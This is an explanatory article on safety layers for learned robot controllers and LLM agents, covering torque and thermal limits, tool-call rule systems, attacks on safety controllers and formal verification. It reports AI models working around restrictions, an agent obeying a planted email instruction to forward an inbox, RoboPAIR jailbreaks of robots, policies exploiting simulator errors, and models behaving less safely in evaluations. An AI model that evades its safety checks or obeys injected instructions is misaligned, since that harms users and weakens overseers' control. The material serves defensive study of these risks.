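Learning alone didn't solve the problem. The team's other learned policy, for rough terrain, kept the robot's wheels on the ground and concentrated heat in particular joints, much as the maker's controller did. The cooler policy was trained with stronger penalties for uneven torque between the legs and for abrupt changes in action. When the researchers restored the rough-terrain settings for both penalties, all three training runs produced a rolling gait without the foot-lifting.

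The cooler gait was also worse at climbing stairs. In simulation, it climbed steps of up to 7 cm in at least 90% of trials, compared with 23 cm for the rough-terrain policy, so the robot switched to the rough-terrain policy on stairs.

### Torque limits that change with speed

A spinning motor generates a voltage that opposes its supply. The faster it spins, the less voltage remains to drive current, so the available torque falls. Many simulations leave this out and allow full torque at any speed up to a fixed maximum.

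*Actuator-Constrained Reinforcement Learning for High-Speed Quadrupedal Locomotion* (Shin, Song and colleagues, 2023) reports a test on KAIST Hound, a 45 kg four-legged robot. The researchers trained one policy with the motor's real limit in the simulator and another without it. Both reached 6.5 m/s in their own simulations. On a treadmill, the policy trained with the limit also reached 6.5 m/s, but the other reached only 4.5 m/s and fell at 5 m/s.

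The simulated limit clipped each excessive torque to the highest value the motor could produce at its current speed. Clipping alone would have caused action aliasing, since all excessive requests would have had the same result. But the reward also penalized abrupt changes in the proposed joint angles, and the penalty applied before the clipping. Excessive requests therefore lowered the reward without adding torque, and the trained policy made fewer of them.

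Tao, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Extending the Speed Limit of Quadrupedal Locomotion via Refined Actuator Modeling*, show that an approximate limit can also cost speed. A motor's voltage has one component that drives the torque-producing current and another that simpler models ignore. The second component grows with both speed and torque, and the two share the same supply:

V_d² + V_q² ≤ V_max²

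V_q is the component that drives the torque-producing current, and V_d is the one that simpler models set to zero. Tao and colleagues trained policies with different motor models, then tested them in a second simulator with realistic limits:

| Motor limit during training | Top speed |
|---|---|
| Full torque up to a fixed speed | 11.0 m/s |
| Torque falls with speed, V_d ignored | 11.7 m/s |
| Torque falls with speed, V_d included | 12.4 m/s |

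The policy trained with the most accurate model ran at 13.2 m/s on a treadmill and 11.65 m/s outdoors on the 36.5 kg robot BlackPanther2, a record for a four-legged robot. The researchers describe the policy trained with the crudest limit as exploiting torque that didn't exist. That torque came from an error in the training simulator, and the policy gained nothing from it when the real limits applied.

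It can also be risky to train with a limit that the real robot lacks. *Towards Low-Gravity Planetary Exploration using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a legged robot that controls its orientation in mid-air by moving its legs. If a joint moves too fast in simulation, a clamp permits only torque that slows it down, but the real robot has no such clamp. A policy that came to depend on the clamp could drive the real joints too fast. *Towards bridging the gap* (2025) avoids this mismatch for joint positions by applying the same clamp in simulation and on the robot, so that no command can push a joint further towards its end stop.

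### Protection against hard braking

The overcurrent protection that hard braking can trigger acts much faster than a thermal cutoff. Wang and colleagues added three features to their training one at a time and tested the resulting policies on a real Unitree G1:

| Features in training | Flips | Breakdancing | Acrobatics |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of the three | Unstable | Unstable | Failed consistently |
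| Speed-dependent torque limits | Stable | Unstable | Unstable |
| Also stronger random disturbances | Stable | Stable | Failed, mainly through power protection |
| Also a penalty for hard braking | Stable | Stable | Stable |

Accurate torque limits were enough for flips but didn't prevent the trips in acrobatics. For those, the team calculated each joint's mechanical power, which is torque times joint speed and is negative during braking. The knees brake hard on landing, so the team added a penalty there that grew with the square of any braking power beyond a fixed allowance.

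This penalty is easier to learn from than one on motor temperature because it comes almost immediately after the actions that caused it. A hard landing produces its braking surge within a fraction of a second. In 157 trials of 24 motions, the final policy succeeded 91% of the time.

### Do these policies work around the cutoff?

A policy would be working around a thermal cutoff if it kept the measured temperature low while some part of the robot still overheated. The temperature records alone can't rule this out, because they come from the motors' own sensors, and heat could move to a part that has no sensor.

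The policies on both robots stayed within the limit. For the Go2, battery power provides a separate check. At the same commanded speed, the robot drew 244 W under the conventional policy and 142 W under the heat-aware one, so it was producing much less heat overall, not just keeping it away from the sensors. On the Go2-W, total squared torque rose, but all 16 motors had temperature sensors and the hottest stayed well below the cutoff.

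The Go2's heat penalty doesn't include the temperature of the robot's body, although in the model 29% of the heat from the calf motors' windings goes straight there. A policy could therefore lower its penalty by moving heat into the body. The large drop in total power makes this unlikely to explain the Go2 result, but the same penalty could fail to protect a robot with heat-sensitive electronics in its body.

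In each case, people identified the heat problem and changed the training to address it; none of the policies learned about the thermal cutoff by triggering it. The Go2-W team, for example, saw the cutoff trip in October and had a cooler policy ready for the December runs. The experiments show that policies can learn to avoid triggering a cutoff when the reward reflects it, but not what a policy would do if it could gain reward by defeating the cutoff.

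The closest thing to evasion in these studies is a failure to follow commands. Wan and colleagues simulated an A1 climbing stairs with a 3 kg load and motors that started at 58 °C, just below the limit. Their correction policy cut overheating from about 70% of trials to less than 10%, but the robot strayed from its path in about 70% of trials. It stayed within its temperature limit by turning away from the route, which slowed the heating. Most of those trials would count as successes if they were judged on temperature alone.

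## Do the findings carry over to software agents?

Software agents built on large language models also run behind fixed layers that check each action before it takes effect. These layers have gaps, partly for the same reasons as robot filters. The findings about training carry over less well, because most of these agents never trained with the layer that checks them. An agent that gets around a rule may be treating it like any other obstacle to its task, such as a broken link or a missing file.

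### From motor command to tool call

In a software agent, the language model is the policy. Its input is the user's request and everything that has happened since. Its output is a proposed tool call, which names a program such as send_email and supplies arguments such as the recipient and the text. A surrounding program runs the call and adds the result to the model's input. The reflex layer sits between the model and the tool.

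The simplest version is a permission list. *Agentao* (2026), a framework for running such agents, allows each proposed call, asks the user about it, or denies it. It runs some hard safety checks before the ordinary rules, so a broad permission further down the list can't override them.

Rule languages can express finer conditions. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) gives each rule a triggering event, a set of conditions and a response. In its example, a user asks an agent to transfer $100 to Bob. Any transfer triggers the rule, which checks whether the recipient is a verified family member. If he isn't, the agent pauses and asks the user to confirm. A rule can also stop the agent, run a predefined action, or make the language model reconsider. Stopping is a trip, and a predefined action resembles a backup controller. Reconsidering isn't a hardwired response, because the replacement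 comes from the same model that proposed the original action.

### One call, from proposal to refusal

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that has to carry out a to-do list in an email. At first, the agent's rules allow it only to search for that email.

1. The agent finds the email, which asks for a summary of recent messages on the user's Slack, a workplace chat service. The rule list has to grow to cover reading email and posting to Slack, and this needs approval.
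2. The agent looks up the user's Slack name. The list now permits Slack messages to that name only.
3. The agent reads the 20 latest emails. One contains an instruction, planted by an attacker, to forward the whole inbox to an outside address.
4. The language model follows the instruction and proposes send_email with that address. The layer looks first for a rule that forbids the call and then for one that allows it. It finds neither, so it blocks the call by default.
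5. The agent receives an error message and goes on to post the summary, which the list permits.

A language model writes and updates the rule list, so the list isn't hardwired. The fixed parts are the check on each call and a logic solver that compares the old list with the new one. If the new list permits anything the old one blocked, the update needs approval, as 6% of updates did in tests. Otherwise it takes effect immediately.

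The default error message gives the reason for the refusal and adds "Please try other tools or arguments", advice that a robot's controller does not get from a torque limit. The message is meant to help the agent finish the user's task, but it also encourages the agent to look for another route, and the language model has to judge which routes are acceptable. *Sapien* (2026) describes a layer that also shows the agent the current rules, so that the agent can plan calls that satisfy them.

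A software agent can change its behaviour after a single override, within the same task and without any training, whereas a robot policy with no memory would propose the same action again in the same state.

### What the benchmarks measured

Shi and colleagues tested Progent mainly against planted instructions. The AgentDojo benchmark gives assistants banking, Slack, travel and office tasks, and hides an attacker's instructions in the data their tools return. Without Progent, 39.9% of these attacks succeeded, compared with 1.0% when it was on. On ASB, a benchmark with ten scenarios, the success rate was 70.3% without Progent and 3.9% with it. The agents completed about as many ordinary tasks as they did without Progent.

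These tests automatically approved every expansion of the rule list to imitate a careless user. On AgentDojo, the first list alone, written before the agent read anything untrusted, reduced the attack success rate to 2.5%. When a person reviewed the lists, no attack succeeded. Most of the remaining failures on ASB involved attack tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones.

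In a different kind of test, the AgentSpec team gave 750 risky user requests, in 25 categories, to an agent that writes and runs code. The agent tried to run a program in 422 cases, and the rules flagged 333 of them. Of the unflagged programs, 58 were in two categories and turned out not to contain the flaw the request had asked for. Without those two categories, the rules flagged 91% of programs. Most of the other misses were in one category, programs that could leak secrets through side effects such as timing, where the rules flagged only 3 of 25. The researchers also judged about one in six flagged programs harmless and let them run.

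In a household-robot benchmark, the rules cut the share of hazardous tasks the agent carried out from as much as 79% in a category to zero. Its success rate on safe tasks also fell, from 58.6% to 54.3%. In eight driving scenarios, the rules prevented every traffic violation, but the rules and the scenarios came from the same earlier project, so this is weak evidence about new situations. Checking the rules' conditions took about 1 to 3 milliseconds, while a typical run of the household or coding agent took 10 to 25 seconds.

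Such comparisons measure how much protection the rules give. They resemble the on/off test for dependence, but they don't test whether training behind the rules weakened the model, because these agents hadn't trained with the rules.

The rules themselves are a common source of error. When Wang, Poskitt and Sun had OpenAI's o1 model write them from examples, the rules caught 87% of risky programs. Some protected only the files named in the examples, and another banned all pouring, even to water a houseplant. *ToolGuardian* (2026) points out that a rule set can give the same answer every time and still be wrong or incomplete.

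### Later tests are less clear-cut

Two studies differ on whether fixed checks help an agent with ordinary work. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) reports that a few small checks on tool arguments and database records raised task success by blocking forbidden changes that would have made the task impossible to complete. But *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) found no significant effect from the checks it measured on tau2-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks. It also notes that enforcement systems are hard to compare because each comes with its own benchmark. A check can raise success only if the agent would otherwise make the mistake it blocks, so the results probably depend on the agent and the tasks.

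Existing benchmarks are also poor tests of rules that depend on history, such as "pay only after a manager has approved". According to *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), the recorded runs mostly lack approvals, timestamps and changes of state. Without that information, general rules about the order of events did no better than a list of risky keywords would have. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) cites that study as finding that the general rules raised false alarms on 29.3% of harmless runs.

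### Robots directed by language models

A robot that takes instructions in plain language can have a rule layer above its motor limits. *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) describes one called RoboGuard. Its designers write general rules, such as not harming anyone. A language model that never sees the user's messages combines these rules with the robot's current map and turns them into precise logical conditions. A fixed program then checks the robot's proposed plan against these conditions and replaces the plan if it violates them.

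In one demonstration, a user told a wheeled robot to find a person and collide with them. The map showed nobody at first, so RoboGuard let the robot explore. Once the robot found a person, the language model added a condition against approaching them, and the program blocked the rest of the plan.

The main test used seven harmful behaviours, including blocking an emergency exit and searching for a weapon. Each attack method had 210 trials, covering ten wordings of each behaviour in three kinds of simulated surroundings. RoboPAIR, named in the table, is a program that searches for wordings that get past a model's safety training.

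| How the user asked | Unsafe plans carried out without RoboGuard | With RoboGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Directly | 1.3% | 0.2% |
| With a fixed deceptive template | 82.3% | 0.9% |
| With RoboPAIR, prepared without RoboGuard | 92.3% | 2.3% |
| With RoboPAIR, run against RoboGuard itself | not applicable | 2.5% to 5.2% |

On a real robot, RoboPAIR succeeded in all 35 attempts without RoboGuard and in none with it. The robot completed all the safe tasks with or without RoboGuard.

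Ravichandran and colleagues proved that the final plan always satisfies the logical conditions, so the failures came from conditions that were missing or wrong. In some trials, the language model had to identify a hammer as a possible weapon. When the researchers stopped it from reasoning step by step before writing the conditions, the attack success rate in one environment rose from 4.3% to 12.8%. The guarantee also depends on the map, since RoboGuard can't protect a person who isn't on it.

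The last row of the table is the closest case to optimisation against a rule layer, though the optimiser was an attacker's program rather than the robot's policy. Full access to the guard's internal state raised the program's success rate to only 5.2%. But each attack used 15 queries to a language model, whereas the Road Runner agent played about 16 million frames before it found its exploit. The 5.2% figure therefore doesn't show how well the guard would work against a policy trained with the guard in place.

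### Why a tool-call rule is harder to make complete

A torque limit restricts a single number, but a software agent's actions can't all be measured on one scale. They include any text it can send and, if it has a tool for running code, any program it can write. A shield built from a finite model needs a list of states and actions, which nobody can draw up for an agent with a web browser. Nobody can compute such an agent's largest safe set either, so Oh and colleagues' theorem about perfect filters gives no assurance here.

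Many different actions can also have the same effect. An agent that isn't allowed to email a document could share a link to it or post it in a chat. By default, Progent blocks anything not on its list, which closes many of these routes as long as each permitted tool does only one narrow thing. But a tool for running code can have a vast range of effects, so if the list permits one, the rules have to restrict the programs it runs.

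Safety layers for software agents judge an action from a description of it. One AgentSpec rule checks a program's text for a web address outside an approved list and for a command that prints or saves the result. The AgentSpec paper acknowledges that tracing the data through the program would be more accurate. Even a complete description of a call may not show whether it is safe. Sending an email is harmless when the user asked for one, but it can leak private data when the user asked only for a summary. A torque clamp avoids this problem because it acts on the same quantity it is meant to limit.

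Newer systems give the check more information:

- *NOMOS* (2026) describes a check that relies on facts from tool results and the user's messages, never on the model's own claims.
- *ActGov* (2026) adds context to each call, such as where an argument came from.
- *VIGIL* (2026) applies rules to the whole sequence of calls, which can catch a harmful combination of permitted steps.
- *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) traces how earlier events led to a call, even across several cooperating agents.

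With these additions, a description captures more of an action's consequences, but someone still has to anticipate which facts matter. Some harm also doesn't involve a tool call. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that Progent doesn't address attacks on the agent's written answers.

### General goal pursuit or training against the layer?

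Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) includes some cases in which the company's Claude models worked around a restriction. Because it is a collection of unintended actions, it can't show how often agents stop when something blocks them, or why some carry on.

When a software agent works around a rule layer, training against that particular layer is often an unlikely explanation. A developer typically trains the language model once, and many customers add their own rules afterward, when it is too late for those rules to shape the model. But training on long tasks may well reward a model for getting past failed commands and missing files. A refusal from a rule layer reaches the model as text, much like any other error message.

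If a company did train an agent with its rule layer in place, and getting past the rules raised the reward, training would select for behavior that exploits the layer's errors, as it did in Road Runner. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would need to train two copies of one model on the same tasks for the same time, one with the layer and one without. They could then test both copies on that layer and on an unfamiliar one that is equally strict but has different gaps.

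| Test | Expected from general goal pursuit | Expected from training against the layer |
|---|---|---|
| Copy trained without the layer | Works around it about as often as the other copy | Works around it much less often |
| Copy trained with the layer, facing the unfamiliar one | Works around both about equally often | Does much better against the familiar layer |
| Timing | Usually tries another route after a refusal | Often uses the gap at the first attempt |

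The results could still be ambiguous, because a model trained against many different layers might have learned a general skill at getting past them and would then do well against the unfamiliar one too. The published tests of AgentSpec, Progent and RoboGuard can't resolve this, because they used models that had already finished training.

How a model interprets the test could also distort the results. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) studied how six models respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles. All six behaved less safely in evaluations than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation measured substantially improved the results if the description was correct and worsened them if it was not. An agent might therefore work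 around a rule because it interprets the task as a test of resourcefulness. Researchers would have to keep the task's apparent purpose the same for both copies and both layers, and check the results against ordinary use.

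## Can outsiders or operators trigger, disable or attack the layer?

People can interfere with a reflex layer even when learning can't alter it. An opponent can provoke overrides, an attacker can falsify the layer's readings or rewrite its program, and an operator can switch it off because it stops the machine too often. The clearest harm has come from operators. In 2018, a test car killed a pedestrian while its factory-fitted emergency braking was switched off.

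### Opponents who provoke overrides

If a filter steers a robot away from every possible collision, anyone can make the robot stop or turn aside by walking towards it. *Turning Safety into Competence*, a study from September 2026, tested filtered robots against opponents. Two Unitree Go2 robots start at opposite ends of a 5.2 by 3 m field, and each tries to reach the other's end first. A robot loses at once if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision. In a collision, the robot that was closing in faster is at fault.

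The researchers trained a filter against a simulated adversary that tried to make the robot fail. They then trained a playing policy with this filter in place and kept the filter on during the matches. The eight baselines were four methods that teach safety and play together, each tested with and without the same filter added after training. Every pairing of methods played 3,900 simulated games. A second version of the game has one attacker and one defender. The table gives average win rates.

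| Training method | Even game: no filter → filter added | Attack and defence: no filter → filter added |
|---|---|---|
| Episode ends at a violation | 56.0% → 51.3% | 68.1% → 46.0% |
| Fixed penalty for violations | 52.8% → 53.5% | 51.4% → 41.6% |
| Adaptive penalty | 37.2% → 44.6% | 63.0% → 49.5% |
| Violation budget in each update | 37.6% → 40.5% | 22.3% → 30.6% |
| Trained with the filter | 76.5% (filter always on) | 77.5% (filter always on) |

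In the even game, adding the filter after training raised the share of games without a violation by up to 22 percentage points but hardly changed who won. In the attack-and-defence game, the filter lowered the win rates of three of the four methods. The researchers explain that these policies keep proposing unsafe actions, so the filter intervenes often and disrupts their play.

They also estimated exploitability, which measures how badly a policy does against its most damaging opponent. In the even game, this is the opponent's wins minus its losses, divided by the number of games. The policy trained with the filter scored 0.11, and the baselines scored 0.54 to 0.75. If no games were drawn, the most damaging opponent won about 56% of its games against the filtered policy and 77% to 88% against the baselines. But all the opponents came from the nine methods in the tournament. A policy trained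 to beat the filtered robot might expose more weaknesses.

The study also extends Oh and colleagues' theorem about perfect filters to games. Suppose both players have perfect filters and neither can gain by changing its strategy. Then neither could gain by switching to another safe strategy in the unfiltered game, because that strategy was already available with the filter on.

This result holds only if both sides play safely. A perfect filter would still protect the robot from a reckless opponent, because it accounts for anything the opponent might do, but the robot could fail at its task. Some of the simulated opponents had no filter, but they lost if they caused a collision. A person who blocks a delivery robot for fun faces no such penalty. The trained filter wasn't perfect, since the robot broke a rule in 10% of the even games.

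Each method without an added filter played ten rounds as attacker and ten as defender against a human. The robot trained with the filter scored in seven attacking rounds and stopped the human in seven defending rounds. The best baseline scored in five and stopped the human in six, so the difference is too small to be conclusive. Another baseline committed no violations in its ten defending rounds but never stopped the human, because it only walked across the field.

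### False temperature readings

A thermal cutoff depends on a sensor reading, which an attacker may be able to falsify. *Trick or Heat* (2019) showed that attackers could shift temperature sensors' readings without tampering with the equipment, by exploiting an unintended effect in the sensors' amplifiers. Several real temperature-control systems acted on the false readings, and no temperature alarm went off. The researchers proposed a prototype circuit that detects such interference, and began working with a US government cybersecurity team to notify the manufacturers.

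A false temperature reading can disable a cutoff or trigger it. If a robot trips at 86 °C, a reading that is 10 °C too low would let its motor reach 96 °C, and one that is 10 °C too high would stop it at a harmless 76 °C. The same error would also affect a policy that receives the reading. For example, the Olaf robot's policy lowers the head as the neck motor warms up, so a falsely low reading could remove both protections. The heat-aware policy that Ségas and colleagues trained for the Go2 takes no temperature input, so a false reading would not change its gait.

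Engineers can detect a large error in a temperature reading by comparing it with another measurement, such as motor current. In the one-motor model of the Go2, a motor that starts at 25 °C and holds 10 N·m should reach about 56 °C after five minutes. If the sensor still showed 30 °C, either the sensor or the model would be wrong. An error of a few degrees would be much harder to distinguish from ordinary model error.

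### Triton: malware in a plant's safety controllers

In a chemical plant, the reflex layer is called a safety instrumented system. It consists of sensors, logic solvers and final control elements that bring the process to a safe state when it violates a preset condition (Industrial Cyber, *TRITON malware ‘will likely continue’ threatening ICS systems, global critical infrastructure sector*).

According to the FBI, attackers used malware called Triton against the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in the Middle East in June and August 2017. They reached the safety system through the company's office and industrial networks. They had designed the malware for one controller model running a specific version of its internal software. The attack ended without an accident when the safety system shut the plant down. The US government attributes the malware to TsNIIKhM, a research institute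 controlled by the Russian government.

In March 2022, the US Department of Justice unsealed an indictment over the attack. A day later, the FBI issued a new warning, which Vumetric's *Triton malware still a threat to energy sector, FBI warns* (2022) summarises.

Unlike a thermal fuse, the plant's safety controllers relied on software. The process they protected could not change that software, but someone with access to the network could. Many robot safety filters are also software, and disabling one would be especially dangerous if the policy had come to depend on it.

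### The Uber crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo with its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking. Both turned off automatically whenever Uber's self-driving system was in control, as it was at the time of the crash.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, gives two reasons for this in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The two companies' radars used the same frequencies and could misread each other's signals. The car's brake module also had no rule for choosing between conflicting braking commands.

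When Uber's own system detected an emergency, it held back braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the human operator took over. Uber told investigators that it feared false alarms would cause extreme and unnecessary manoeuvres without this delay. The NTSB's preliminary report, quoted by the Los Angeles Times (2018), had said that emergency braking was off under computer control "to reduce the potential for erratic vehicle behavior".

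| Time before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 s | Radar detected Herzberg but classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 1.5 s | The system kept changing its classification, and discarded her earlier positions each time |
| 1.2 s | The system predicted a collision and began the one-second delay |
| 0.2 s | The delay ended, an alert sounded and the system began a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 s | The operator turned the wheel, with the car at 39 mph |

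The system also limited how hard it could brake (7 m/s²) and how quickly braking could build up (5 m/s³). If braking within these limits could not prevent a collision, the system slowed the car only gradually, even though harder braking would have softened the impact. From a steady speed, 1.2 seconds of braking within both limits would slow the car by only about 8 mph, so without the delay it would probably still have hit her, though at a lower speed.

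Volvo later simulated how its own braking would have responded to 20 variations of Herzberg's movement. The simulated car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, and Volvo had an interest in the result. Still, the NTSB concluded that switching off Volvo's systems without fully replacing them had removed a layer of protection.

Uber relied on the human operator instead. Its system did not alert her when it began the one-second delay, and she had looked away from the road for about five of the six seconds before the crash. The NTSB found that the probable cause was that she was distracted by her phone, and that Uber's inadequate risk assessment and supervision contributed. A few months earlier, Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one.

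After the crash, Uber changed its radars' frequency and worked with Volvo to decide which system's braking command should take priority, so Volvo's emergency braking could stay on. Uber also removed the one-second delay and let braking build up at 20 m/s³, which would slow a car by about 16 mph in 1.2 seconds. It reported no increase in false alarms. But its cars now drove at no more than 25 mph, compared with 45 mph before the crash, so this doesn't rule out the original fear at higher speeds.

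### Sensitive layers and the temptation to switch them off

With a given sensor, a layer that catches more real emergencies usually also reacts to more harmless situations. Outsiders can set it off more easily, and operators have more reason to disable it. Its overall protection is therefore

share of emergencies prevented = share prevented while on × share of time on

Suppose a robot meets 1,000 harmless situations that look dangerous for every real emergency:

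| | Sensitive layer | Tolerant layer |
|---|---|---|
| Emergencies prevented while on | 99% | 90% |
| False stops per real emergency | 20 | 2 |
| Share of time operators leave it on | 60% | 95% |
| Emergencies prevented overall | 59% | 86% |

With these invented figures, the tolerant layer misses ten times as many emergencies as the sensitive one while it is on, but prevents more overall. If operators could not switch off either layer, the sensitive one would prevent more, but people would have to put up with its false stops.

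The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) took that second approach in May 2024, when it required automatic emergency braking on all new cars and light trucks by September 2029. In track tests at up to 62 mph, the car must stop without touching the vehicle or pedestrian dummy in its way. It must also pass two tests for false activation, and manufacturers may not install a control whose only purpose is to switch the system off.

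Carmakers objected that an automatic braking system sensitive enough to meet the standard would brake for no reason more often, according to NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024). In a simulation by their trade association, a car had to respond within 0.35 seconds to avoid a pedestrian who stepped out from behind an obstruction. The association argued that a human driver behind the car could not react that fast, so a false alarm could cause a rear-end crash. Toyota and Volkswagen asked NHTSA to allow contact at up to 6 mph.

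NHTSA refused, estimating that for pedestrians alone this would lead to 2,192 more minor injuries, 34 more moderate or serious ones and one more death each year. It replied that nobody had data showing false alarms would increase, but its own analysis assumed their rate would stay the same. It also argued that some extra rear-end crashes would be unlikely to outweigh the benefits, which it put at 17 to 21 times the costs. It prefers to deal with false braking through defect investigations and recalls, because the situations that cause it are too varied for a fixed set of tests.

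NHTSA's *Automatic Emergency Braking Errors* (2025) covers about 250,000 Daimler trucks that may brake for obstacles that aren't there. The agency reviewed 347 reports, of which 24 involved a crash and one a death. Daimler said most false activations were very brief and slowed the truck by 5 mph. A different braking system on the same truck models had a significantly lower complaint rate, which suggests better design can reduce false stops.

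NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) closed an inquiry into 695,000 Teslas that slowed suddenly while cruise control or automated driving was on. This "phantom braking" was separate from the cars' emergency braking. Reports covered nearly 26,000 vehicles, but the agency identified no collisions. Drivers typically pressed the accelerator to override the braking, so they could correct a false activation without disabling the whole system. Reports to NHTSA fell to three in the first half of 2026, though the agency did not rule out a defect.

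Carmakers have met a voluntary commitment to fit automatic emergency braking to nearly all new US vehicles up to 10,000 pounds, according to *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) from IIHS, a US road-safety institute. The stricter federal standard is less certain, because the carmakers' association challenged it in court in January 2025. *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026) reports that the case has been on hold since February 2025.

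On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the main deadline to September 2031. Its *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* says that current systems still have difficulty avoiding contact consistently at high speed and in low light. A safety group quoted in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) called the delay unnecessary and dangerous. NHTSA is also asking for data on false braking and its risks. Such data are needed to check the carmakers' prediction of more false stops and the agency's assumption that their rate will stay the same.

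## How is a reflex layer verified?

Regulators test automatic brakes on a track, but these tests cover only a few of the situations a car will meet. A mathematical proof can cover every situation, though only within a model of the machine. Engineers therefore combine proofs with checks during operation, hardware tests and deliberate searches for failures. Some of this evidence depends on how the learned controller behaves, so retraining the controller can invalidate it.

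### What a proof has to show

To prove that a safety filter works, engineers have to establish three statements, called proof obligations:

- No permitted action leads out of the safe set.
- Every state in the safe set has at least one permitted action that the machine can carry out.
- The running program applies the same rule as the model.

For the example cart, the safe set consists of the states where d ≥ v²/(2b). Under full braking, the distance left shrinks at a rate of v. The distance needed to stop shrinks at the same rate, because

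d/dt [v²/(2b)] = v·(−b)/b = −v

The cart's spare distance therefore stays constant under full braking until it stops, so full braking is always permitted. The filter rejects any action that would make the spare distance negative. A cart that starts in the safe set can never leave it, provided the program and the brakes match the model.

Machines with more complicated motion need longer proofs. Cao, Song and colleagues (2026), in *LLM2Cert*, let a language model propose the safety formula and used separate programs to check it. One of their examples has two state variables, x₁ and x₂. The language model proposed a control rule and the formula

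W = 1 − x₁² − x₂²

which is positive inside a circle of radius 1. The proof then needed four statements:

| Obligation | In the example |
|---|---|
| The control rule respects its limits | Both control inputs stay between −1 and 1 |
| Every starting state is inside the region | The system starts within 0.6 of the centre |
| No unsafe state is inside the region | All unsafe states lie within 1 of the point (2, 2) |
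| At the edge, the system always moves inwards | W rises at a rate of at least 0.3 |

SMT solvers, which search for a counterexample to a formula and can prove that none exists, settled every obligation except the one about the edge. The edge formula contains a cosine, and the only suitable solver timed out after 30 seconds. A language model then wrote proofs in Lean, a proof assistant whose small core program checks every step. Lean rejected the first two and accepted the third. A mistake by the language model can waste time, but it would not make Lean accept a false proof.

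The method verified 81 of 105 test systems, including 22 that the SMT solvers could not settle alone. However, only 25 of the 105 systems have five or more state variables. A humanoid with 29 joints has at least 58, because each joint has a position and a speed. *Foundations of Machine-Checked Control Theory in Lean* (2026) introduces an open-source library of control theorems, which later researchers could reuse instead of proving the same basic results themselves.

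The proof in the example also covers only one control rule. A different rule might push the system out of the circle. A filter's proof is more general because it holds for any action the policy proposes.

### When the real machine differs from the model

Suppose the cart's brakes are worn and deliver 1.5 m/s² instead of 2. At 1 m from the wall and 2 m/s, the cart appears to be just inside the safe set, and the filter orders full braking. The cart hits the wall at

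√(2² − 2 · 1.5 · 1) = 1 m/s

The proof contains no mistake, but it applies to a cart with better brakes.

*ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) detects such mismatches during operation. It derives two checks from a proved model. The control check compares each command with the commands the model permits. The plant check compares the next sensor readings with the changes the model allows. If either check fails, a fallback takes over.

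ModelPlex resembles the Simplex architecture. According to *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019), it differs in that its checks come with their own proof and cover the whole model, including the physical surroundings.

Mitsch and Platzer's running example is a water tank that must not overflow. The tank holds at most m litres and now contains x. The controller sets a flow f, where a negative value drains the tank, and it runs again within ε seconds. The control check requires

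f ≤ (m − x)/ε

Suppose a 100-litre tank holds 99 litres and ε = 2 seconds. The controller may then add at most 0.5 litres per second. If it adds 0.2 litres per second, the level should be 99.4 litres after two seconds. If the sensor shows 99.8 instead, the plant check fails before the tank overflows, and the fallback can start to drain it.

The fallback works only if the drain can remove more than the unexplained inflow adds. Mitsch and Platzer's guarantee likewise holds only if the real system differs from the model by no more than a known amount. Without such a limit, the checks still detect deviations when the sensors take readings, but the fallback is no longer guaranteed to work.

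The cart shows why detection alone may come too late. After 0.1 s of full braking, the model predicts a speed of 1.8 m/s, while the cart with worn brakes moves at 1.85 m/s. A good speed sensor would reveal the difference, but by then the cart has 0.81 m left and needs 1.14 m to stop. If the engineers had allowed for a braking deceleration as low as 1.5 m/s², the filter would have begun full braking at 1.33 m, and the cart would have stopped in time. A brake test in an open area before the shift would also have exposed the fault.

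### From model to machine code

A correct rule can still fail because of rounding, a programming error or a faulty compiler. Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018), in *VeriPhy*, closed this gap for a small wheeled robot by linking a series of proofs:

1. They proved that a model of the robot never hits an obstacle.
2. ModelPlex derived the control and plant checks from that proof.
3. A program replaced exact numbers with intervals that a computer can store. If rounding leaves the result of a check uncertain, the program counts the check as failed.
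4. A compiler with its own correctness proof turned the program into machine code.

The model describes a robot at distance d from an obstacle, with a top speed of V and at most ε seconds between decisions. The control check permits a new speed v if

v = 0, or d ≥ εV and 0 ≤ v ≤ V

The robot may keep driving only while it has at least εV of distance left, where V is its top speed and ε is the longest time between decisions. It can't travel further than that before its next decision, so it can always stop in time. With a top speed of 25 cm/s and up to 0.22 s between decisions, the distance is 5.5 cm. The model treats stopping as instantaneous, but the real robot needs about 2.5 cm to stop, so the team built that distance into the sensor reading.

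In the tests, the robot started 75 cm from an obstacle. The researchers ran one correct controller and one designed to speed up near the obstacle. With the faulty controller, the fallback took over at about 4.6 cm from the obstacle, and the robot stopped at about 2.6 cm. The robot also stopped in time when the obstacle moved towards it. In simulation, the team added large errors to the distance readings and an adversarial obstacle. The plant check detected both, and the fallback prevented a collision, although the proof doesn't guarantee that outcome once the model no longer fits.

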